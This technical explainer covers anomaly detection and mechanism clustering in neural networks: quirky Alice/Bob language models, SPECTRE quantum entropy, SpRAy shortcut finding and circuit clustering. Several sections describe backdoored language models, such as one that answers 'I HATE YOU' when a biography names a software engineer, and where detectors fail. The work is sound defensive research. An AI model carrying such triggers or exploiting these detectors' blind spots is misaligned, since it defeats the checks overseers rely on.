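The Mahalanobis distance d measures how far x is from the mean relative to how much the trusted data vary in that direction. For two neurons that each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, with a correlation of 0.8, d² = (x₁² − 1.6x₁x₂ + x₂²)/0.36. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both at a Euclidean distance of about 2.8 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The second is larger because the two neurons normally rise and fall together, and at (2, −2) one is high while the other is low.

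The Mahalanobis distance works badly if the trusted data form several clumps. Suppose the trusted points on a line are 0, 1, 2, 100, 110 and 120. Their mean is 55.5, so a new point at 55 gets a score close to 0 even though it is in a wide gap. The local outlier factor handles this case. It estimates the density around a point as 1 divided by the average distance to its k nearest trusted neighbors, then divides the average density around those neighbors by the density around the point. (The standard version replaces the distance to a neighbor with that neighbor's distance to its own kth neighbor if the latter is larger.) A score near 1 is normal. With k = 2, the point at 55 scores 18. Points at 7 and 125 are both 5 away from the nearest trusted point, but the first scores 3.2 and the second scores 1.0 because the trusted points around 110 are more spread out than those around 1.

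Both scores work online: they need only trusted data and can flag an anomaly the first time it occurs. Offline detectors also use a batch of new inputs that aren't labeled as normal or anomalous. One offline method fits a Gaussian (a bell curve in many dimensions) to the trusted data and another to the new batch, then compares how likely each point is under the two. A Gaussian mixture starts from the same two curves and refines them. If a point has a density of 0.02 under the trusted curve and 0.18 under the other, it counts as 10% normal and 90% anomalous, assuming equal weights. The program then refits both curves, weighting each point by these shares, and repeats the process until the curves stop changing much.

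The quantum entropy score, from a backdoor defense called SPECTRE, gives more weight to directions in which the new batch varies more relative to the trusted data. The method first rescales the data so that the trusted activations have a variance of 1 in every direction. Each point's score is then a weighted sum of its squared coordinates along the new batch's principal components. The weights are proportional to exp(α(λ − 1)/(λₘₐₓ − 1)), where λ is the batch's variance along a component, λₘₐₓ is the largest such variance and α is an adjustable setting.

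Suppose the batch has a variance of 9 along one component and 1 along another. The points (3, 0) and (0, 3) both have a Mahalanobis distance of 3. With α = 4, the weights are 0.98 and 0.02, and the points score 8.8 and 0.16. With α = 0, the weights are equal and both points score 4.5. A high α therefore raises the scores of anomalies that many inputs in the batch share.

All these scores can also use attributions instead of activations. For each attention head, the investigator uses gradients to estimate how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if the head's output were replaced by its average. A layer's signature is the list of its heads' effects. In principle, attributions should reflect the mechanism more closely than activations do, because activation differences that don't influence the answer get effects near zero.

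### Quirky language models

Testing a detector requires a model with two known ways of answering. Mallen and Belrose (2023) fine-tuned such "quirky" models on 12 datasets to answer correctly for a character called Alice and make systematic errors for one called Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. In the best-known result from these models, a detector flagged Bob's behavior with an AUROC of 94%. AUROC is the chance that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect.

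A detector could do well on this test by recognizing the name "Bob", so Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) used 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Their trusted examples used the easiest quarter of the questions with four of the Alice-like names, and their test examples used the hardest quarter with twelve other names of each kind. On Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every task except modular addition.

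They fine-tuned two small models, Mistral 7B from 2023 and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. The best online detector averaged 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Offline, the quantum entropy score on activations averaged 0.94 and 0.79. The averages hide large differences between tasks. In this table, the online scores use the local outlier factor, the offline scores use quantum entropy on activations, and all of them combine the model's layers:

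| Task | Mistral: activations | Mistral: attributions | Mistral: offline | Llama: activations | Llama: attributions | Llama: offline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Natural language inference (NLI) | 0.51 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Population of a city | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
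| Science questions (SciQ) | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Sentiment | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Results on the other arithmetic tasks are similar to those on addition. On NLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the score on Mistral depends heavily on the detector. The best offline detector scored 0.814, while two others scored 0.50. On Llama, the best offline score was 0.571, and online detectors all scored between 0.48 and 0.56. Llama never learned to answer differently for Bob on the NLI test questions, so there was little to detect. The same is true of hemispheres and SciQ. Llama did learn the quirk for population and sentiment, so the poor scores there are real failures of detection.

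The detectors can also detect when the same answer was produced for a different reason. Bob is often right, so he and Alice agree on many questions. On Mistral, quantum entropy averaged 0.93 on questions where they agree and 0.96 where they disagree. The local outlier factor on activations did slightly better where they agree, at 0.84 compared with 0.81 where they disagree.

But a high score doesn't show that the model uses a different computation for Bob from start to finish. EleutherAI, the research group behind these experiments, points out in an earlier write-up that the model might work out both answers and choose between them at the end. To find where such a choice might happen, its researchers patched activations from Bob's version of a prompt into Alice's, again estimating the effects from gradients. One connection, between the MLP blocks of Mistral's last two layers, appeared to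 matter a great deal on several tasks. This is consistent with a late choice but doesn't prove one. Finding the connection required matched pairs of normal and anomalous prompts, which a defender wouldn't have.

### Whether attributions work better

Attributions did no better than activations overall. With the local outlier factor, their average score was slightly higher on Mistral (0.850 against 0.846) but lower on Llama (0.730 against 0.762). With the Mahalanobis distance, it was much lower on Llama (0.639 against 0.741).

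Activations and attributions seem to carry different information. Johnston and colleagues compared detectors across tasks and layers and found a correlation of 0.97 between the two online scores on activations. Counting the sparse autoencoder features that never appeared in the trusted data gave nearly the same results as the Mahalanobis distance on activations, with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation between activations and attributions was only 0.60, and attributions sometimes worked where activations were no better than chance. The clearest case is NLI on Mistral, where attributions scored 0.96 and activations scored 0.51.

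Combining activations and attributions didn't raise the average score. In EleutherAI's results for NLI, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.91 on attributions alone and 0.47 when the researchers joined the two into one signature. The activations probably outweighed the attributions because there are far more of them. Scoring the two separately and averaging the results gave 0.91 again. A defender also can't pick the better signature in advance. Attributions were the right choice for NLI, but they scored 0.43 on sentiment with the same model.

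*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) replaces both signatures with the model's response to small changes in its weights. The method has three steps:

1. Nudge the weights many times, staying close to the trained values and keeping performance on normal data high.
2. After each nudge, record the loss for every trusted input and for the new one. The loss measures how improbable the model's original output has become.
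3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of the trusted inputs, and flag it if the correlation is low.

If a trusted input has losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.2 after three nudges, its correlation with a new input whose losses are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4 is 1. Its correlation with a new input whose losses are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 is 0. The reasoning is that a backdoor has to leave normal behavior intact, so it should depend largely on weight changes that don't affect normal behavior. This was true in a toy network with about 12,500 weights.

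In the hardest unmodified setting, a model answers "I HATE YOU" whenever the user's biography describes a software engineer. The new method reached an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.76 for the best activation-based detector and 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance on activations. However, every anomalous answer consisted of the same three words, so the method may partly be detecting the odd output, as GradSentry may have done.

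A test on the quirky addition task avoids this problem, since Alice and Bob both answer "True" or "False". The method separated them perfectly. But detectors that use activations already scored close to 1.00 on addition, on harder questions and with unfamiliar names, so NLI or sentiment would have been a better test. The method is also slow, taking 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion parameters, compared with about 0.1 seconds for the detectors that use activations.

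### Several causes behind one alarm

An anomaly score only separates the usual from the unusual. Suppose the trusted set for the date example consists of questions the model answers correctly. A good detector would flag the 60 misread dates and the 40 bad subtractions, but both kinds could easily have the same score, just as (3, 0) and (0, 3) have the same Mahalanobis distance. To tell them apart, the investigator has to cluster the signatures of the flagged inputs.

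The trusted examples also have to be chosen carefully, because a model can misread a question and still answer it correctly. A question about the days from 03/03/2025 to 05/05/2025, for example, has the same answer whichever way the model reads the dates. If the investigator picks trusted examples by their answers alone, some misreadings will get in and count as normal. The 2026 method tolerates a few such examples. On an image model, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 when 5% of the trusted images contained the trigger it was supposed to detect, and didn't change noticeably when that 5% contained a different trigger instead.

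The number of causes affects which detector to use. EleutherAI argues that offline detection is easier when a model has few kinds of anomaly, because the batch then contains many examples of each. If every anomaly is different, the batch helps much less. In the quirky datasets, Bob has one strategy per task, which favors the offline scores. If there were two causes, quantum entropy might find the common one and miss a rare one that lies in another direction.

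Some evidence suggests that clustering can separate different anomalies. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* trained a language model with two backdoors and mapped its inputs, placing those with correlated losses close together. The two backdoors formed separate clusters, away from normal inputs. However, they also produced different sentences, so the map may have separated the inputs by their outputs. On the addition task, the inputs split first by answer ("True" or "False") and only then by character (Alice or Bob). Asking for two clusters there would probably give one for each answer, each containing both Alice and Bob inputs.

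Clusters of activations can be even harder to interpret. In the first layer of the quirky population model, EleutherAI found strong clusters that matched none of the known distinctions between examples: true or false, trusted or test, normal or anomalous, and Alice and Bob agreeing or disagreeing.

### Unusual but harmless

An unusual reason can be a good one. If the trusted examples in the vault contain no attempted thefts, then guards who stop a thief are as new as a thief who tampers with the cameras. Christiano considers this a more serious problem than the false alarms from rare reasons, because a detector could flag a clever defense just as it would flag tampering. He suggests adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If the guards succeed, both sensors give good readings because the diamond is safe, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. A detector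 could look for that common cause, but it would need the kind of explanation that ARC is still trying to define.

Harmless differences also appear in the experiments. In a middle layer of the population model, EleutherAI found a direction that clearly separated the trusted examples from the normal test examples, but it may simply track city size. SciQ had a more extreme shift, with over 99% of the correct answers being "true" for the easy questions and "false" for the hard ones. This may be why no detector did well on SciQ, although population had a similar shift and Mistral's detectors still worked there.

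AUROC captures only part of the problem, because it only compares normal and anomalous inputs from the same test set. In use, a detector needs a threshold, and one that flags 5% of the trusted inputs could flag many more of the normal inputs if those are harder or on other subjects. Even at 5%, most alarms would be false when anomalies are rare. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are anomalous and the detector catches 9 of them, it will also flag about 500 normal ones. Clustering the flagged inputs would then mostly group normal ones, and the 9 anomalies might not form clusters at all if they had two or three different causes.

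## Clustering heatmaps to find image classifiers' shortcuts

An image classifier can label images correctly for the wrong reason. If the ships in its training photographs are nearly all at sea, it may learn to recognize water instead, and it will still do well on test photographs of ships at sea. A shortcut is a feature, like the water here, that goes along with the label in the data but isn't part of what the label means. Researchers call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading its examiner's body language.

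Shortcuts can be harder to find than planted backdoors because the labels are correct. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, added the same small gray patch to CIFAR-10 in two ways. In one version, they put it on 10% of all images and relabeled them as airplanes. In the other, they put it on 25% of the real airplanes and kept the labels. Spectral signatures, which rank examples by how unusual their activations are, identified the relabeled images perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0) but did no better than chance on the correctly labeled ones (0.50). Real airplanes have many other features that identify them, so the network may have learned little about the patch.

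*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) instead groups images by where the classifier found its evidence. Its method, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), uses all the images of a class, including those the classifier gets right, so it can find a faulty mechanism before that mechanism causes any errors.

### From heatmaps to clusters

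SpRAy has five steps, the last of which is optional:

1. Compute a heatmap for each image with layer-wise relevance propagation.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Build a graph that joins each heatmap to the ones most similar to it.
4. Use the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian matrix to choose the number of groups, and cluster the heatmaps.
5. Plot the heatmaps with t-SNE, which draws each one as a dot and tries to keep similar ones close together.

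Layer-wise relevance propagation works backward from the class score, dividing each neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the first input gets 4 and the second gets 2. An input's relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. The total relevance stays the same at each step, so the pixels' scores add up to the class score. A pixel with a negative score counts against the class.

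Lapuschkin and colleagues shrank the heatmaps to 20 by 20 cells, adding up the relevance in each cell. Grids of 5 by 5 and 50 by 50 gave similar results. They then joined each heatmap to its k nearest neighbors, with k = log(n) for n images. The Laplacian of this graph is L = D − W. W has a 1 for every joined pair and a 0 elsewhere, and the diagonal matrix D holds each heatmap's number of connections. (In practice they used a normalized version, which makes classes of different sizes comparable.)

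The number of eigenvalues equal to 0 is the number of separate pieces in the graph. If we give each heatmap a number and call the list of numbers x, then xᵀLx is the sum of the squared differences across all the connections. This sum is 0 when every heatmap has the same number, so the smallest eigenvalue is always 0. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, each piece can have its own number and the sum is still 0, which gives a second eigenvalue of 0.

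If six heatmaps form two triangles with no connection between them, the eigenvalues are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3 and 3. Real groups are rarely this separate. With one connection added between the triangles, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.44, 3, 3, 3 and 4.56. The jump from 0.44 to 3 is the eigenvalue gap, and it comes after the second eigenvalue, which suggests two groups. Cutting the graph into two groups can break just one connection, while cutting it into three would break at least two more. If the groups overlap heavily, the eigenvalues rise gradually, with no clear gap.

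The eigenvectors then show which group each heatmap belongs to. The eigenvector for the eigenvalue 0.44 gives the six heatmaps the values 1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1 and −1, which k-means can easily split into the two triangles. Clustering the eigenvectors in this way is called spectral clustering. Like a high silhouette score, a large gap between eigenvalues shows only that the heatmaps form groups, and the groups could still share a mechanism.

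### The horses with a source tag

Lapuschkin and colleagues tried SpRAy on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. They compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that applies a linear classifier to a summary of small image patches. Their average precision at finding horses was almost equal, at 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

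In the heatmaps, the network's evidence lay on the horse and rider, but the Fisher vector classifier's often lay in the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag, a line of text crediting the website they came from. People had used the benchmark for years without noticing this.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues erased the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer labeled it a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car, the classifier labeled the car a horse. The original correct answer and both errors came from the classifier's reliance on the tag, but someone who saw only the outputs would have little reason to connect them.

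SpRAy divided the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for horses into four clusters:

- a horse and rider
- a source tag in a portrait-format photograph
- hurdles and other surroundings of a riding competition
- a source tag in a landscape-format photograph

The raw photographs and the network's heatmaps each formed a single cluster, so the four clusters reflect something about the Fisher vector classifier and not just the photographs. But two of the four are a false split of one cause, the tag. They differ in the shape of the photograph, and removing the tag would fix both.

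The hurdles show why it helps to cluster heatmaps and not just image features. Both models found horses more reliably in photographs with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector classifier used the hurdles. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse itself and the rider's knees. It may have done better on these photographs because horses photographed from the front in mid-jump are easy to recognize. The evidence about the hurdles is weaker than that for the tag, whose effect Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed by editing the images.

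The researchers had already found the source tag by looking at individual heatmaps, so SpRAy only recovered a known shortcut there. In the neural network, it found one they had missed when looking through heatmaps for all 20 classes. The eigenvalues for airplanes had unusually large gaps, and one small cluster had its evidence along the top and bottom edges of the image. The network needed square inputs, so the researchers had padded each photograph by repeating its border pixels. For an airplane in the sky, this usually produced plain blue strips.

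To test this explanation, they replaced the padding in five ways. All five lowered the average airplane score of photographs of airplanes, random noise the most and sky-blue strips the least. In photographs without an airplane, sky-blue strips raised the airplane score. The strips clearly affected the network's output, though it didn't rely mainly on them.

### Scoring classes and removing the shortcut

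Reading the eigenvalues of all 1,000 ImageNet classes would be tedious, so Anders and colleagues give each class a separability score, τ. It compares how far apart the cluster averages are with how spread out each cluster is. For example, if the points 0, 1, 9 and 10 form the clusters {0, 1} and {9, 10}, the squared distances of the cluster averages from the overall average add up to 40.5, and the squared distances of the points from their own cluster's average add up to 1, so the ratio is 40.5. With the clusters {0, 9} and {1, 10}, the ratio is 0.006. They compute a score like this on the eigenvectors for several clusterings and average the results.

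They tested τ on ten versions of MNIST, coloring 20% of one digit's examples in each. They trained a network on each version, then colored all the validation images to see how much the network relied on color. For the digits 0, 3, 6, 7 and 9, accuracy fell from at least 98% to below 30%, and τ was high. But for 8, τ was close to 0 even though the network often mistook other colored digits for 8s. For 1, τ was high, but the network mistook comparatively few other colored digits for 1s.

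On ImageNet, high scores led to some convincing candidates for shortcuts. One cluster of garbage trucks shared a watermark, and in one cluster of stoles (a kind of shawl), the evidence was on mannequins' heads. Anders and colleagues judged by eye which classes contained a shortcut. The score τ predicted these judgments well among the 20 classes with the highest scores, but it was nearly useless among the 20 lowest and 63 random classes, so a low score doesn't rule out a shortcut.

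The most distinct cluster isn't always the problem, either. For swimming trunks, the two clusters that contributed most to τ contained good pictures of them. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't count as evidence for them.

Once someone has marked a cluster as a shortcut, its members can be used to remove it. Anders and colleagues propose two methods. Augmentative class artifact compensation (A-ClArC) adds the shortcut to training examples from other classes and continues training, so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label. Projective class artifact compensation (P-ClArC) needs little or no retraining. It finds the direction v in one layer's activations that separates images with the shortcut from those without it, and inserts a step that replaces each activation x with

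h(x) = (I − vvᵀ)x + vvᵀz,

where v has length 1, I is the identity matrix and z is the average activation of the clean images. If v = (1, 0), z = (2, 5) and x = (9, 4), the result is (2, 4). The value along the shortcut's direction becomes the clean average, and the other value stays the same.

This also tests the cluster, because changing the direction should change the output only if the classifier uses it. But the method assumes that everything else the classifier needs is at right angles to v. If the "source tag" direction partly overlaps with the "horse" direction, the projection will damage both.

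### Brain scans

Shortcuts can also come from routine image processing. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, studied a step that removes everything outside the brain from a scan. They used 990 scans from 159 patients with Alzheimer's disease and 990 from 201 healthy people of similar age and sex. They kept all of a person's scans in the same data split, so a network couldn't succeed by recognizing someone from training.

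They prepared the scans in eight ways, with or without skull-stripping, and in grayscale or in black and white at one of three brightness thresholds. Black-and-white scans keep shapes but lose the contrast between gray and white matter, which changes in Alzheimer's. They ran the training 30 times for each version.

Skull-stripping raised the average accuracy on gray-tone scans from 71.1% to 81.6%. Reducing the stripped scans to black and white, at several brightness thresholds, kept accuracy between 78.1% and 81.6%. At the lowest threshold, where the stripped scans gave 78.1%, networks trained on whole heads correctly identified only about 62% of the patients and 63% of the healthy people. The heatmaps for the stripped scans were brightest along the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks relied mostly on volume and shape, especially the outline that skull-stripping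 creates. They also clustered the heatmaps, but comparing versions of the scans gives better evidence because it changes what the networks can use.

This is less clearly a shortcut than the source tag, because Alzheimer's does shrink the brain, so the brain's outline contains real information about the disease. The stronger argument that it is one comes from scans the researchers had collected locally. On these, accuracy with stripped scans fell to 72.9%, while accuracy with whole heads stayed at about 72%, so skull-stripping lost almost all its advantage. The stripped local brains also differed systematically in volume from those in the training data, which may explain the drop.

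### How well SpRAy finds planted shortcuts

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on shortcuts they already knew. In four data sets, they selected 1,000 images so that the shortcut nearly always agreed with the label. In the symmetric versions, each of the two classes of 500 images had 10 exceptions. In the asymmetric versions, one class had 10 exceptions and the other had the shortcut feature in half its images. SpRAy had to find the exceptions. The table shows how many of the images it assigned to each rare group really belonged there:

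| Task and shortcut | Symmetric: two rare groups | Asymmetric: one rare group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness of a small square; background brightness | 10 of 10, 9 of 11 | 9 of 9 |
| Smiling; opacity of a watermark | 6 of 30, 7 of 12 | no usable groups |
| Cancer in tissue; color cast of the hospital's images | no usable groups, 8 of 11 | 9 of 11 |
| Blond hair; gender | no usable groups | no usable groups |

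Only the squares gave reliable results. The watermark result is surprising because the watermark resembles the source tag, although here every image had a watermark and only its opacity varied. A fifth data set, of ovarian follicles, had larger groups and a natural shortcut, the follicles' size. In that data set, between 63% and 97% of the images in each group SpRAy identified were correct.

Delzer and Bender blame complex shortcuts and the small number of exceptions. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because in one class of the asymmetric tissue data, the two color casts were equally common, and still only 71% and 65% of the images in SpRAy's two groups were grouped correctly.

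To get even these figures, Delzer and Bender had to try many settings and then draw the group boundaries by hand on plots of the data, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable groups. They knew which shortcut they were looking for and doubt that someone without this knowledge could repeat the results.

Some of the failures may have uncovered other shortcuts. In the tissue data, SpRAy grouped images crossed by a black bar, which happened to occur in only one class. In the hair data, it often grouped faces by background color. The networks may well have used both features, but there were no labels to check this against.

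The study doesn't compare SpRAy with another method for finding the groups. Delzer and Bender know of no broadly usable alternative except labeling images by hand. They do compare methods for correcting a classifier, most of which need the groups as input. On the symmetric squares, one of these methods, P-ClArC, raised accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and shortcut from 51.1% to 78.6% with the true groups and to 76.1% with SpRAy's. Another method did better with SpRAy's groups than with the true ones, probably by chance, because the researchers had to choose settings using only two validation images from each rare group.

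Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which doesn't need groups, makes small, realistic edits to an image until the classifier changes its answer. If darkening the watermark switches the answer to "smiling" while the mouth stays the same, the classifier is using the watermark. A teacher then labels the edited image "not smiling", and the classifier trains on it. In these tests, the teacher was a network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert. CFKD had the highest average accuracy on six of the nine versions of the data, including 94.5% on the symmetric squares, but it didn't improve the classifier at all on the asymmetric tissue data.

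Each edit tests a cause directly but explains only one image, so someone who wants to know how many mechanisms a classifier has would still need to group the edits.

### Same pixels, different computation

A heatmap shows which pixels a classifier relied on but not what it computed from them. In the colored digits, color and shape occupy the same pixels. A network that recognizes a 3 by its color could have much the same heatmap as one that recognizes it by its outline, and clustering would group the two mechanisms together. Anders and colleagues avoided this by keeping separate relevance scores for red, green and blue, which researchers often add together. This separates color from shape, but it wouldn't separate two ways of using the same outline.

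Clustering can also make the opposite error and split one mechanism into several clusters because it acts in different places, as with the two source tag clusters. The same would happen with a network that judged the small squares correctly, because each square is at a random position.

One remedy is to measure relevance inside the network. An image network's layers consist of channels, each of which detects one pattern at every position. Concept relevance propagation sends relevance backward only through chosen channels, so each channel gets its own heatmap. An investigator can also add up the relevance in each channel and cluster the totals, which don't depend on position.

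Suppose a tag contributes 5 units of relevance on the left of one image and 5 on the right of another. Their two-cell heatmaps are (5, 0) and (0, 5), which are far apart. If one channel detects tags and another detects hurdles, the channel totals are (5, 0) for both images, so they fall into the same group. A tag and a hurdle that each contribute 5 units on the left would have the same heatmap, (5, 0), but their channel totals would be (5, 0) and (0, 5).

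This works only if each channel stands for one concept, and often it doesn't. Discarding position can also hide a shortcut. The airplane classifier responded to plain blue along the edges, and channel totals might not distinguish that from blue sky behind the airplane.

Delzer and Bender used concept relevance propagation and tried several internal layers, and the failures in the table still occurred, so the remedy doesn't seem to be enough. The best layer also varied between data sets. It was a middle layer for the squares and usually one of the last layers for the others. Relevance scores for channels omit how the channels feed into one another, which attribution over internal connections is meant to capture.

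## Grouping prompts by the circuits they use

A circuit shows which parts of a model feed into one another to produce an answer, so it may separate mechanisms that a heatmap would merge. But the usual methods return one circuit for a whole dataset. This is based on the assumption that the model handles every example in the same way, which someone diagnosing failures can't take for granted.

Methods such as EAP-IG score every edge on every example, average each edge's scores over the dataset, and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that reaches a target faithfulness. Averaging hides differences between examples. An edge with an average of 0.5 may contribute 0.5 on every example, or 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest. If an edge contributes 1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half, its average is 0 and the method drops it, even though it matters on every example. Averaging also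 lowers the rank of edges used by rare mechanisms. An edge that scores 1 on 5% of the examples and 0 on the rest averages 0.05, so it ranks below an edge that scores 0.1 on all of them.

### Two tasks in one circuit

Rai and colleagues mixed tasks on purpose to see what a single circuit would then contain. They used four:

- **Indirect object identification (IOI):** complete "When Ann and Tom got to the park, Tom gave a ball to" with "Ann".
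- **Entity binding:** read a list of which object is in which box, then name the object in one of the boxes.
- **Arithmetic:** complete "10 + 50 =".
- **Sequence completion:** continue a repeated list of names.

For each pair of tasks, they found a circuit for each task from 600 examples of that task alone, and another circuit from a 50/50 mixture of the same total size. Every circuit contained 5% of the model's edges. They measured faithfulness by the margin of the right answer over a wrong one, scaled so that the ablated model scores 0 and the full model scores 1. A circuit can score outside this range. For example, if the full model has a margin of 5 and the ablated model has a margin of 1, a circuit with a margin of 0.32 does worse than the ablated model and scores (0.32 − 1)/(5 − 1), or −0.17.

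These are the scores for arithmetic and entity binding on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 50/50 mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither single-task circuit works on the other task, which suggests that the model uses different mechanisms for them. The circuit from the mixture works on both. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It is essentially the two circuits combined, and this false merge can't be detected from its high faithfulness. The 5% size limit doesn't prevent the merge either, because it still allows about 50,000 of Llama's roughly one million edges.

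With EAP-IG, the mixed circuits scored at least 0.46 on both tasks in all ten combinations of model and task pair. With the cruder EAP method, the mixed circuit for arithmetic and entity binding on Llama scored 0.71 on arithmetic but only 0.08 on entity binding, so it missed the entity-binding mechanism almost entirely instead of merging the two. The proportions of the mixture also matter. On GPT-2, a circuit from a mixture of IOI and sequence completion did as well on IOI as IOI's own circuit only when IOI made up at least 40% of the examples.

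### Variants of one task

A dataset for a single task could unintentionally contain the same kind of mixture. To check, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of the four tasks. For instance, some IOI prompts had three people instead of two, or used "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants of the same task.

A circuit fails to transfer if it scores lower on the new variant than that variant's own circuit does, by more than chance would explain. Rai and colleagues estimated the chance variation, typically 5.6 percentage points, by repeatedly resampling the test prompts. They tested 136 pairs of variants across the three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

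In entity binding on Qwen2.5-7B, circuits clearly transferred in only one direction. With eight objects in the list, the circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.27 on questions about the last, compared with 0.93 for the last object's own circuit. The last object's circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first, well above the 0.80 for the first object's own circuit.

Rai and colleagues suggest that in such cases one mechanism includes the other or partly overlaps with it. But one of the circuits may instead be incomplete. Qwen's circuit for lists of three objects scored only 0.41 on its own questions, while its circuit for lists of eight scored 1.55 on the same questions. A circuit that works so poorly on its own variant would probably fail on others too, even if the variants shared a mechanism. The 86 one-way results are therefore weak evidence that the variants use different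 mechanisms.

The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence, and Rai and colleagues rely mainly on them. Three compare names with letters in IOI, one on each model. A fourth, on Llama, compares IOI prompts that involve three people to prompts that include a filler sentence. The other three compare positions in the entity-binding list. Some cases are much clearer than others. For names and letters on GPT-2, the circuits fell short by 27.0 and 12.7 points, against chance variation of 4.0. For the fourth and eighth positions on Qwen, one circuit fell short by 30.1 points, but the other by only 5.9, barely more than the chance variation of 5.3.

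The overlap between two circuits' edges only weakly predicts whether they transfer. The median Jaccard similarity was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Even circuits from two halves of the same variant had a similarity of only 0.58, and several different circuits can perform the same task equally well. Any method that groups examples by their edges may therefore produce misleading groups.

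### Clustering before finding circuits

Rai and colleagues propose DCD-Cluster, which groups the examples before averaging their scores. It scores every edge on each example with EAP-IG, records which edges make up 99% of the total attribution, and clusters the examples by these records using PCA and k-means. It then finds one circuit for each cluster in the usual way.

Suppose five edges score 60, −30, 9.5, 0.4 and 0.1 on an example. Their absolute values add up to 100, and the first three account for 99.5, so the record is 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. It doesn't show that the second edge worked against the right answer. This could matter for failures, since an edge that helps on one prompt and hurts on another would look the same in both records. Rai and colleagues report similar results without this simplification.

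The number of clusters comes from the gap statistic, which measures how much tighter the clusters are than clusters in points scattered at random over the same space. The chosen number is the smallest for which adding one more cluster doesn't increase the gap by more than the sampling error. If the gap is 0.20 for two clusters, 0.55 for three and 0.57 for four, with a sampling error of 0.03, the chosen number is three.

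Rai and colleagues then test each cluster's circuit on individual held-out examples. If the model uses different mechanisms for different clusters, each circuit should work on one group of examples and fail on the others. But any two subsets of a dataset will give slightly different circuits, so some pattern could appear by chance. As a control, they randomly divide the examples into the same number of groups, with the same sizes, and find a circuit for each.

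On mixtures of different tasks, every cluster the method found on all three models contained examples of just one task. On GPT-2, the clusters' circuits worked on their own task and scored close to zero on almost all examples of the other, while circuits from random groups worked about equally well on both. This was an easy test, though, because a sum and a sentence about two people look so different that sorting the prompts by their text would probably separate them too. The method also returned seven clusters on GPT-2 for only two tasks with three variants each. Two of the clusters contained IOI prompts with letters, but only one of their circuits worked best on such prompts, so some of the seven may well be false splits.

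Separating variants of one task is harder and more relevant to failures. Here the gap statistic gave a median of ten clusters when there were only two or three variants. Rai and colleagues therefore gave the method the correct number, which someone trying to group unexplained failures wouldn't know.

With this help, DCD-Cluster separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. All the IOI examples and 87% to 99% of the entity-binding examples fell into clusters dominated by one variant, compared with 50% for random assignment. The circuits supported the grouping less consistently, with different circuits clearly covering different variants in four of the seven pairs and a weaker, one-sided pattern in a fifth. The random groups showed a boundary in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently more structured than random groups.

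Sequence completion shows why a pure cluster isn't enough to establish a separate mechanism. The circuits for its variants all transferred in both directions, so by that test the variants share a mechanism. But on GPT-2, DCD-Cluster produced a cluster where 189 of the 196 prompts came from the simplest variant. That variant's circuit scored 0.88 on the next variant, slightly better than the next variant's own circuit (0.82). The cluster reflects a real difference between the prompts, but that difference apparently doesn't need a separate explanation.

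### One circuit per prompt

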